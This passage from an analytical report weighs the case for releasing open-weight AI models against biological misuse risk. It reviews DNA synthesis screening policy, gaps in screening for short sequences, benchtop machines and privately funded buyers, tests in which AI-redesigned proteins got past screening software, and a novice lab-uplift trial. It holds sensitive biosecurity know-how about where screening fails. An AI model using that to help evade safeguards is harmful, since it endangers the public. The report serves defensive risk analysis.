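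The example also assumes that the defense works equally well at three times the volume. That may be true of automated checks, but people can review only so much, as in Kapoor and colleagues' example of overwhelmed police. If a team of moderators receives 100 harmful images a day and can remove 90, its pass-through rate is 10%. If the volume triples and the team still removes 90, the rate rises to 70%, and the number of images that get through rises from 10 a day to 210.

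A gain in laboratory skill does not necessarily raise the risk proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future laboratory trial in which access to language models produced a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

But AI can also increase the risk in ways that a skills test won't detect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the added risk came from more attackers, more frequent attempts, higher success rates and greater damage, with no single factor dominating.

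### Defenses that fail together

The third example has two defenses, each with a pass-through rate of 10%. If they work independently, 1% of attempts get through both (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose a common cause disables both 2% of the time. Every attempt gets through during those periods, and 1% get through otherwise, so the overall rate is about 3% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01). Assuming independence makes the risk look about a third as large as it is. Adding another defense with the same weakness would help only a little, because the overall rate could not fall below 2%.

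A single cause, such as poor maintenance, can affect both a piece of equipment and its backup. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* reports that such common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems at American nuclear power plants. After a failure, plant operators often test the backup to show that it was never at risk. The commission doesn't accept a successful test as proof, because the organizational fault behind the failure could still have affected the backup.

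Outside defenses can also share a cause of failure. Two DNA suppliers might use the same screening software, or one round of budget cuts might weaken both laboratory inspections and disease surveillance. Testing each defense separately on ordinary days would show a pass-through rate of 10% for each but would not reveal the 2%. The released AI model could also be a common cause if it helped the same person get past both defenses.

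Differences among attackers can have a milder effect of this kind. If half of them get past each defense 18% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, each defense still lets through 10% of attempts on average. But 1.6% of attempts get through both, rather than 1%, because the people who pass one defense are mostly the more capable ones. To multiply the rates correctly, a developer needs to know how well each defense works against people who have already beaten the previous one.

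*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticized a similar formula for terrorism risk, partly because it didn't adjust for correlations. Process safety engineers multiply failure rates this way only for independent protection layers, which are auditable safeguards that work separately from one another.

### A defense that weakens after release

Since published weights stay in circulation, a developer also has to consider how well a defense will work in later years. In the fourth example, the pass-through rate rises steadily from 28% to 50% over five years, perhaps because suppliers cut back on checks. The average rate is 39%, so 10 capable attempts a year would lead to an expected 19.5 successes over the period, compared with 14 if the rate stayed at 28%. If attempts also rose steadily from 10 to 20 a year, the expected total would be about 30, with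 more of the attempts coming when the defense was weakest.

The developer of a closed model can respond before much of this harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case in which a hypothetical developer keeps testing its safeguards and promises to correct any problem within a month. They simulated what would happen if someone found a way to defeat all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a one-month response would have been fast enough.

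For an open-weight model, only whoever controls the outside defense could bring the pass-through rate back down. The release argument must therefore include a forecast of how well they will run it for as long as the weights remain useful to an attacker.

### How attackers respond

The calculations so far assume that attackers ignore the defenses. In reality, some will give up, some will get caught, and others will look for a way around the defenses. The formula can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

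Deterrence lowers N, the number of capable attempts. The Institute for Progress compares DNA screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars carried one, but thieves couldn't tell which, and thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it. If screening discouraged half of the 10 capable attempts in the first example, expected successes would fall from 2.8 to 1.4. *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism* counts deterrence as a separate benefit for this reason, alongside better detection and less damage. The comparison with car theft is rather optimistic, because someone planning mass murder may be much less afraid of arrest than a thief is.

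Detection matters most when attackers can try again, so a supplier that refuses an order contributes considerably less if it tells nobody. The 63% figure for three tries assumed that nothing happens to a buyer after a refusal. If suppliers report refused orders, and half of those buyers are arrested or give up after each failure, the chance of success within three tries falls to about 42%.

Adaptation usually helps the attacker. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how it can invalidate a calculation whose probabilities were correct when the defender made it. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either concentrate on one plan, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or prepare for both, reducing either toll to 200,000.

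A defender using a conventional analysis would predict B, because it is more likely to work, and defend against it alone. This ignores the possibility that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would succeed. If so, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns B would fail and switches to A. Preparing for both then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

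Brown and Cox also point out that a patient attacker can wait until success is likely. In the fourth example, an attacker who waited until the end of the five years would face a pass-through rate of 50%, rather than the average of 39%. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option that does best in the worst case across a range of plausible probabilities. A developer relying on DNA screening could calculate the harm using a pass-through rate of 28%, for buyers who guess, and 100%, for buyers who know which companies don't screen. If the release is acceptable only at the lower rate, the argument depends on attackers not finding out who screens.

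### Which inputs are missing

Researchers can measure part of the pass-through rate by placing test orders with suppliers. They have no comparable way to measure how many attackers know which suppliers don't screen, or how often a common cause might disable several defenses at once.

The number of capable attempts and the harm per success are even harder to estimate. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI on one kind of attack, the experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities of success. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, even though cybercrime happens often enough to leave records. By contrast, the Institute for Progress knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. That history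 limits how high past risk could have been, but it can't show how many people would try with help from a better model.

For biology, the alternative is expert judgment. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A release argument that uses these estimates should present them as informed opinions about an event with almost no track record.

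Some results don't depend on the missing inputs. If attempts triple, the pass-through rate must fall by two thirds to compensate, whether there were 10 attempts a year before the release or one in a decade. A developer can also work backward from a limit on risk. If it will accept no more than one successful attack per century, it can tolerate one capable attempt every 28 years at a pass-through rate of 28%, but only one per century if every attacker knows which suppliers don't screen. The developer would then have to explain why it expects so few attempts.

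## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Release arguments about biology rely more on DNA suppliers than on any other outside party. Researchers have tested both the suppliers and their screening software, but the results don't give a single rate at which hazardous orders get through. How much screening helps depends on the customer, the supplier's location and the length of the sequence.

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Genes are usually hundreds or thousands of nucleotides long. Nucleotides are the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. Suppliers also sell much shorter strands called oligonucleotides, or oligos. Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA on site, so they may not need to order it.

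### What happens to an order

A supplier that screens takes roughly these steps, although companies differ in how thoroughly they do each one:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is. Staff may look at publications, institutional affiliation and sanctions lists.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software flags a sequence of concern, a person looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use.
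4. The supplier makes the DNA, delays the order or refuses it, and may report the customer to the authorities.
5. The supplier keeps a record, which can help investigators trace who bought what.

*Beyond sequence similarity* explains that the screening software finds an order's best match in a large database and flags the order if that match is a known sequence of concern. This catches known threats and close variants. It can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything in the database, and it sometimes flags harmless sequences that come from a regulated organism. The customer check is a separate safeguard, but it can't replace the sequence comparison.

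False alarms make screening slower and more expensive because someone has to investigate each one before the supplier can ship. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, a leading comparison program, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a sequence of concern. In 2009, two of the largest suppliers proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a list of dangerous sequences. Critics said this would work less well than many companies' existing practices, and the proposal's backers withdrew it within months (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

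The Institute for Progress considers checking customers the main expense of screening today, since free software can compare sequences. It cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would cost 7% to 20% of the price of a customer's first order.

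Suppliers have also lacked an agreed definition of what to flag. When the institute published its essay in June 2026, no government had issued a sufficiently detailed standard, and suppliers were checking orders against different databases. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, software developers, policymakers and scientists, has categorized more than 1.1 million sequences in the hope that regulators will adopt its work.

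An early trade group worked out a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders, but Epstein and colleagues say reporting is still difficult. Companies have to weigh it against protecting their customers' trust and intellectual property.

### Why synthesis is a chokepoint

The Institute for Progress essay draws on a months-long assessment, conducted with several research partners, of more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. It concludes that none is as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, whereas restricting a more specialized supply affects only the threats that depend on it. A DNA order also reveals much more about a buyer's purpose than an order for petri dishes does, because the supplier sees both the sequence and the customer.

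Gene-length DNA is also hard to make accurately, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell it. Of these, 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so a few governments could regulate most of the industry.

The description fits oligos less well. Up to five times as many companies make them, and their short sequences reveal less about the buyer's intent. Benchtop machines let customers make DNA in their own laboratories, where no supplier sees the sequence unless the machine has built-in screening. Screening also does nothing to stop someone who obtains a live pathogen, which the institute's essay treats as a comparably important chokepoint.

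### Who screens without being required to

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Four years later, a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA to show how little suppliers checked, after consulting scientists on how to make the order as harmless as possible. In November 2009, five companies responded to growing concern by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers.

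The consortium includes large companies in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and China. Because its members attest to their own compliance, a DNA company executive called the arrangement largely an honor system in The Scientist. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

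The companies that don't screen have economic reasons. Screening costs money, the public gets most of the benefit, and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA back to a supplier that keeps poor records. A company that skips the checks may also win orders from competitors that screen.

Researchers have tested this voluntary system by placing orders themselves. An Institute for Progress essay describes a 2025 study that suggested many suppliers were shipping potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other specialists strongly disputed the study's methods. The essay also draws on direct involvement in one unpublished study and a review of evidence from two others, conducted in 2023 and 2024, and reports that these support the same general conclusion. Some suppliers that claimed to screen orders did so poorly.

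The researchers kept those results private to avoid revealing which suppliers were vulnerable. This is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the conclusion, and the writers work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds and promotes DNA screening. Still, several studies using different methods reached similar conclusions, and industry and government took part in the unpublished ones. A developer claiming that voluntary screening stops most dangerous orders would be contradicting the best available evidence, with no published catch rate to support the claim.

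### American rules from 2024 to NSTM-6

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) recommended that suppliers screen their orders and made buying from suppliers that did so a condition of federal life-science funding. The requirement applied to researchers, so a supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore it.

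*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more and verify the legitimacy of customers whose orders the software flagged. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for signs that several short sequences belonged together. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained in a compliance guide that suppliers could choose their own software. Suppliers also attested to their own screening.

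On 5 May 2025, before the second stage could begin, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues still called the path forward uncertain.

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the policy's terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The table compares the policy with the 2024 framework.

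| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned for October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that screening works | Suppliers' own word | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the screening systems and sends test orders |
| Benchtop machines | Covered their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited offline use |
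| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

Certified suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against their institution. The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

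NIST's testing is the most important change for a release argument because it could eventually produce independent evidence about suppliers that no developer could gather alone. Before then, NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screeners and suppliers. NTI notes that these duties depend on available funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments to the journal *Science* from American researchers, some of whom welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would arrive. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that the policy leaves sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only to new benchtop machines. The policy encourages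 manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to.

The larger gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework*. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to extend screening to such work, but NSTM-6 only says that agencies should implement the policy in a way that encourages wider use. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

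Congress could close this gap by requiring suppliers to screen their orders and customers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to impose that requirement, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Major suppliers and the heads of several leading AI companies have urged Congress to make screening mandatory.

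Neither bill had passed by 12 November 2026. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would probably have to introduce a new one. The Commerce Department would then need time to write the rules, and NTI proposes giving it a year. A developer that publishes weights in early 2027 therefore can't reasonably assume universal screening in the United States.

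### Rules in other countries

Other governments have moved in the same direction but had not imposed a general duty to screen when Mehta and Hopkins surveyed them in early 2026. The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 that calls for suppliers to screen sequences and customers, but compliance is voluntary and is not a condition of funding. The British government has since named mandatory screening a priority. A cost-benefit analysis cited by the Institute for Progress estimated that mandatory screening would prevent £3.50 in pandemic damage for every £1 spent.

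The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go further than NSTM-6 by requiring every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders, whoever the customer is. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected the act to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also require private companies to screen orders, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

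China and India have no national screening policy. This matters more for China, which has more gene-length suppliers than any other country. However, large Chinese companies such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the IGSC. An international standard, ISO 20688-2, describes how to screen orders, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt it.

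American rules can also influence foreign suppliers. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that American requirements could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the United States. The Institute for Progress spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But the estimate of half depends on a rule for the whole American market, while NSTM-6 covers only part of it, and a foreign company could reserve its best screening for the customers who need it.

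### Tests of the software against AI-designed sequences

Even a supplier that checks every order depends on what its software can recognize. In October 2025, *Science* published a study, led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, of whether AI could weaken this screening. The researchers used AI protein-design tools to alter proteins of concern, changing their sequences but keeping their predicted structures similar. They then ran the altered versions through screening software of the kind suppliers use, and some got past at least one program.

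The software's makers released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The patched software flagged 97% of the altered proteins.

The remaining 3% isn't a reliable pass-through rate for real attackers, because the whole test took place on computers and the researchers didn't show that any of the designs would be dangerous. In a follow-up laboratory study, a team that included Wittmann made altered versions of harmless proteins and found evidence that current design tools may struggle to change a sequence enough to escape the patched software while preserving the protein's function. Many of the missed designs might therefore not have worked. However, the 97% applies only to suppliers that have installed the patched software and act on its warnings.

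In a second test, described in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) examined whether the patched programs could still recognize these altered sequences in short pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences representing proteins of concern, and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison, into nearly 900,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides and ran them through four screening programs. They counted a sequence as caught if a program flagged at least one of its fragments.

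Two of the four programs performed about as well on fragments as on whole sequences, down to roughly 50 nucleotides. The third missed too many dangerous fragments, especially short ones, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of the third and fourth did better. The best software could screen much shorter fragments than the first stage of the 2024 framework required, which was 200 nucleotides.

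Wittmann and colleagues scored each program with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of error into account. It is 1 for a perfect program, about 0 for one that guesses, and −1 for one that is always wrong. With true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN), the formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

At 50 nucleotides, the four programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. A program that examined 100 dangerous sequences and 100 harmless ones would score 0.8 if it caught 90 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10 of the harmless ones, and 0.5 if it caught 75 and wrongly flagged 25. The programs' scores don't convert directly into the share of dangerous sequences that would get through, because the real test had far more dangerous sequences than harmless ones and the programs tended to make different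 kinds of error. The scores do show that a supplier's choice of software makes a considerable difference.

The test is good evidence that cutting up a sequence doesn't by itself defeat well-maintained software. But it was easier than a general test would have been, because Wittmann and colleagues included only altered sequences that at least three of the four programs had flagged in the earlier study. The results therefore can't show how the programs would handle designs they had missed when the sequences were intact. The researchers also developed some of the newer versions in response to the first results, and several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. Their cooperation made the test possible, but a test by an outside examiner such as NIST would provide stronger evidence.

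Wittmann and colleagues expect screening software to become less effective as design tools improve. If AI could produce working proteins with almost no resemblance to known ones, comparing orders with a database would no longer help. Programs that predict what a sequence does, instead of what it resembles, might replace it, but none was ready for suppliers to use. The patches of 2025 worked because researchers found the weakness first and told the companies before publishing. An open-weight developer whose argument relies on screening software also relies on someone continuing to find weaknesses and report them to the companies before publishing.

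### The 80% target

Good screening software helps only if suppliers use it. The Institute for Progress estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. This estimate comes from a model that follows one malicious buyer through a series of chance events. The buyer may give up or be arrested before ordering. Otherwise the buyer chooses a supplier, which may not screen or may screen badly. A supplier that catches the order may report the buyer, and a buyer who remains free may try again.

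The essay describes 80% as "more of a target than a threshold". Coverage of 75% would already be much better than 30%, and 85% would be better still. The estimate is useful as a policy goal, but a developer can't use it as a measurement of how many suppliers screen now. It also counts companies rather than orders. A few large suppliers that screen might handle most of the world's orders while many small ones don't screen, and a malicious buyer can choose one of those.

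The target will be hard to reach without China. If every supplier of gene-length DNA in the United States and the European Union screened its orders, coverage would be 36%. Adding every Chinese supplier would bring it to 69%, and the rest would have to come from voluntary screening elsewhere.

The estimate also assumes that malicious buyers can't easily tell which suppliers screen. The Institute for Progress therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen, even though such lists would reward those companies. It prefers national mandates, because buyers then have to assume that any supplier in the country may be screening.

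NSTM-6 may reduce this ambiguity. Federally funded researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and it would be difficult to tell all of them without other people finding out. Some uncertainty would remain, because an uncertified company might still screen. But a law that covered every supplier would preserve more of it than a certificate that only some suppliers seek.

### Sentinel Bio's warning about short sequences

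The day after the White House issued NSTM-6, Monrad, Janika and Tessa wrote for Sentinel Bio that new techniques for assembling genomes from oligos had made gene-length screening "insufficient as a standalone safeguard" (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). They also warned that, given what AI agents can now do, many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further patches.

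The judgment of Monrad and colleagues deserves weight because Sentinel Bio has invested heavily in DNA screening and has good reason to defend it. In the Institute for Progress essay, its staff had already described oligos as an unsolved problem, but they presented mandatory gene-length screening as the most urgent task. Five months later, Monrad and colleagues still supported the same plan, with more emphasis on short sequences, benchtop machines and better algorithms. They added that screening might one day become less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then prioritize other defenses.

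NSTM-6's limit of 50 nucleotides addresses part of this concern, but it doesn't help with private customers or protect against sequences below the limit. Short sequences are also harder to interpret one at a time. Suppliers would have to share information about their customers to notice that several orders belong together, and the industry has only begun to build a clearinghouse for this. A release argument that cites screening should therefore specify the length of DNA involved, because evidence about whole genes doesn't apply to oligos.

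### What a developer can claim today

The law on DNA screening in November 2026 differs so much between customers that a single statement about it would be misleading. The table gives the foreign rules as they stood in Mehta and Hopkins' survey.

| Buyer | Rule | What a release argument can claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American laboratory with federal life-science funding | NSTM-6, in stages until October 2027 | After that date, new orders of 50 or more nucleotides must go through verified screening, with penalties for violations |
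| American company, privately funded laboratory or individual | No general federal duty; two bills pending | Many large suppliers screen voluntarily |
| Buyer from a British supplier | Voluntary guidance | The government asks suppliers to screen, and some do |
| Buyer from a supplier in the European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Some suppliers screen voluntarily, but the proposal adds no legal protection yet |
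| Buyer from a supplier in New Zealand | Stalled bill | No legal protection |
| Buyer from a Chinese or Indian supplier | No national policy | Some large Chinese suppliers attest that they follow the IGSC protocol |
| Owner of an older benchtop machine | Outside NSTM-6's rules for new machines | Almost nothing |

The best protection will apply to federally funded buyers, who matter least to most release arguments. Someone without laboratory training who hopes to cause an outbreak with a model's help is unlikely to have a federal research grant. NSTM-6 could still stop that person if certified suppliers screen all their customers in the same way. This seems plausible, because running two screening systems is inconvenient, but a developer would have to ask the suppliers whether they intend to continue screening everyone.

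The 28% pass-through rate in the earlier worked example is based on targets for 2030, and no published test supports using it for 2026. A developer could ask the researchers behind the unpublished purchase tests to share their results in confidence, then have an independent reviewer check whether its release argument still holds. Without such evidence, the developer can fairly claim that screening would stop some malicious buyers and discourage others, but not that it would stop most of the people its model had made capable.

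## Materials, laboratory skill and public-health response

DNA screening alone isn't enough to justify releasing a model's weights, but other obstacles make it harder to turn the model's advice into an attack. Governments restrict dangerous chemicals and pathogens. Laboratory work is hard, and beginners usually fail at it. If someone does release an agent, health agencies can limit the damage.

The difficulty of laboratory work is the only one of these barriers that nobody maintains. This is an advantage for a developer, because the barrier doesn't depend on anyone's promise to maintain it or on public funding. But if better models or cheaper robots make the work easier, nobody will restore the barrier.

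A developer also can't count skill as a separate defense, because the number of capable attempts already excludes people who lack it.

### Controls on chemicals and pathogens

The main controls on materials and laboratory services range from a treaty to companies' own policies.

| Control | Who runs it | Law or custom | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | National authorities; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects | Treaty in force since 1997, which nearly every country has joined | Toxic chemicals and their precursors, in three lists |
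| Australia Group | Export-licensing authorities of more than 40 governments | Informal arrangement that members apply through their own export laws | Exports of listed chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment |
| US select agent rules | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture | Federal law | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins |
| Customer checks at contract and automated laboratories | The companies | Mostly company policy | The customers and projects a company accepts |

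Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemical weapons and close precursors that have few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals that industry also needs. The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, listed or not, but its strictest declaration and inspection rules apply to the listed ones.

Governments designed the convention and the Australia Group mainly to keep states from building arsenals. A developer worried about misuse by individuals has to look at domestic rules, which vary by country and can lapse, as the American program for securing high-risk chemical plants did in 2023.

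The select agent rules screen people more strictly. A laboratory must register before it holds a listed pathogen, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Such rules protect less well against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from an Army researcher who worked with anthrax legitimately.

Lists also cover only the threats people thought to include. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model and, within hours, had it propose tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them new. Someone would still have to make such a molecule, and its precursors might be on a list even if the product wasn't. For biology, CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms. It places that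 ability considerably beyond today's AI but possibly closer than it seems. For a model released this year, lists are therefore a better defense now than over the whole period in which people will use its weights.

Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the 2010 American guidance for DNA suppliers, says in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that he and his colleagues specified which sequences were dangerous but did much less to understand customers' intentions. Enforcement is also weak, and *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists enforcing the existing protections on materials and equipment as a priority. A developer that cites these controls needs evidence of how well they work in practice, comparable to the results of the test orders that researchers have placed with DNA suppliers.

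### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instructors on tasks that modeled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose a harmless virus and supplied the laboratory and materials.

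The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models that cut a beginner's chance of success by three quarters and with models that more than double it.

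The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group tended to do better on other measures. About 69% of its members completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

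*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect. That is fair for the models tested, but the upper end of the range, a 2.6-fold gain, would be large enough to matter.

The trial helps developers in one respect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Trial participants could use o3 but did not become competent virologists. Written tests like those that OpenAI and Meta cited for their open models may therefore overstate how much practical help a model gives beginners.

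But the barrier isn't absolute even without AI. Five people completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a chatbot or a teacher, although the tasks were simpler than real work and nobody had to combine them into a single project.

### Why participants failed

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) from SecureBio and RAND examined how much this mattered by going through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

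In the DNA-assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them before doing any work by hand. The original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. A closer analysis found that only 29 people had a combination and a method in their final attempts that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

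Across all 56 participants, the success rate was 21%, which would suggest that manual skill was the main obstacle if everyone had planned correctly. Only 29 did, and 41% of them succeeded, so much of the failure came from a choice that a better model could have made for the participants. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other 27 might have failed at the bench anyway. The 41% may overestimate how often those 27 would have succeeded with a correct plan, since participants who planned well may also have been more skilled at the bench.

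Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Better planning advice might not lead more beginners to finish all three tasks, and no one has yet published a comparable trial with 2026 models. But the analysis rules out the most reassuring interpretation of the original result, that a lack of hands-on skill would hold beginners back however good the models became.

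### What the trial can't establish about open weights

A developer publishing a model in late 2026 can't rest its argument on a null result from mid-2025. Open-weight models are only months behind the closed frontier, so a leading one published now is probably stronger than any model the participants used. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune them or connect them to specialist software, and isn't limited to 156 hours of laboratory time. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

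In some ways the trial was easier than a real project, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A developer could get much better evidence by running its own trial, using its own model with the refusals removed, but the results would still cover only what people could do with that year's tools.

Researchers also disagree about how much skill an attacker needs. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observes that terrorists and other non-state groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the work is so complex. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people overrate the obstacle posed by tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is gained through practice and hard to write down. They estimate that an unsupervised beginner needs weeks to learn manual techniques, weeks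 to months to learn to run a whole protocol, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual covers. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of those graduates learned from teachers in equipped laboratories, so the number is weak evidence about what a beginner could do alone. The trial supports a middle position on how hard these skills are to learn, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells but very few participants finished all the tasks.

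The number of graduates matters mainly because basic laboratory skill is no barrier to any of them, and a model may help them more than it helps novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial with novices can't measure that gain. A release argument based only on the risk from untrained amateurs leaves out a large group of people for whom the model may supply exactly what they lack.

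### Automated and contract laboratories

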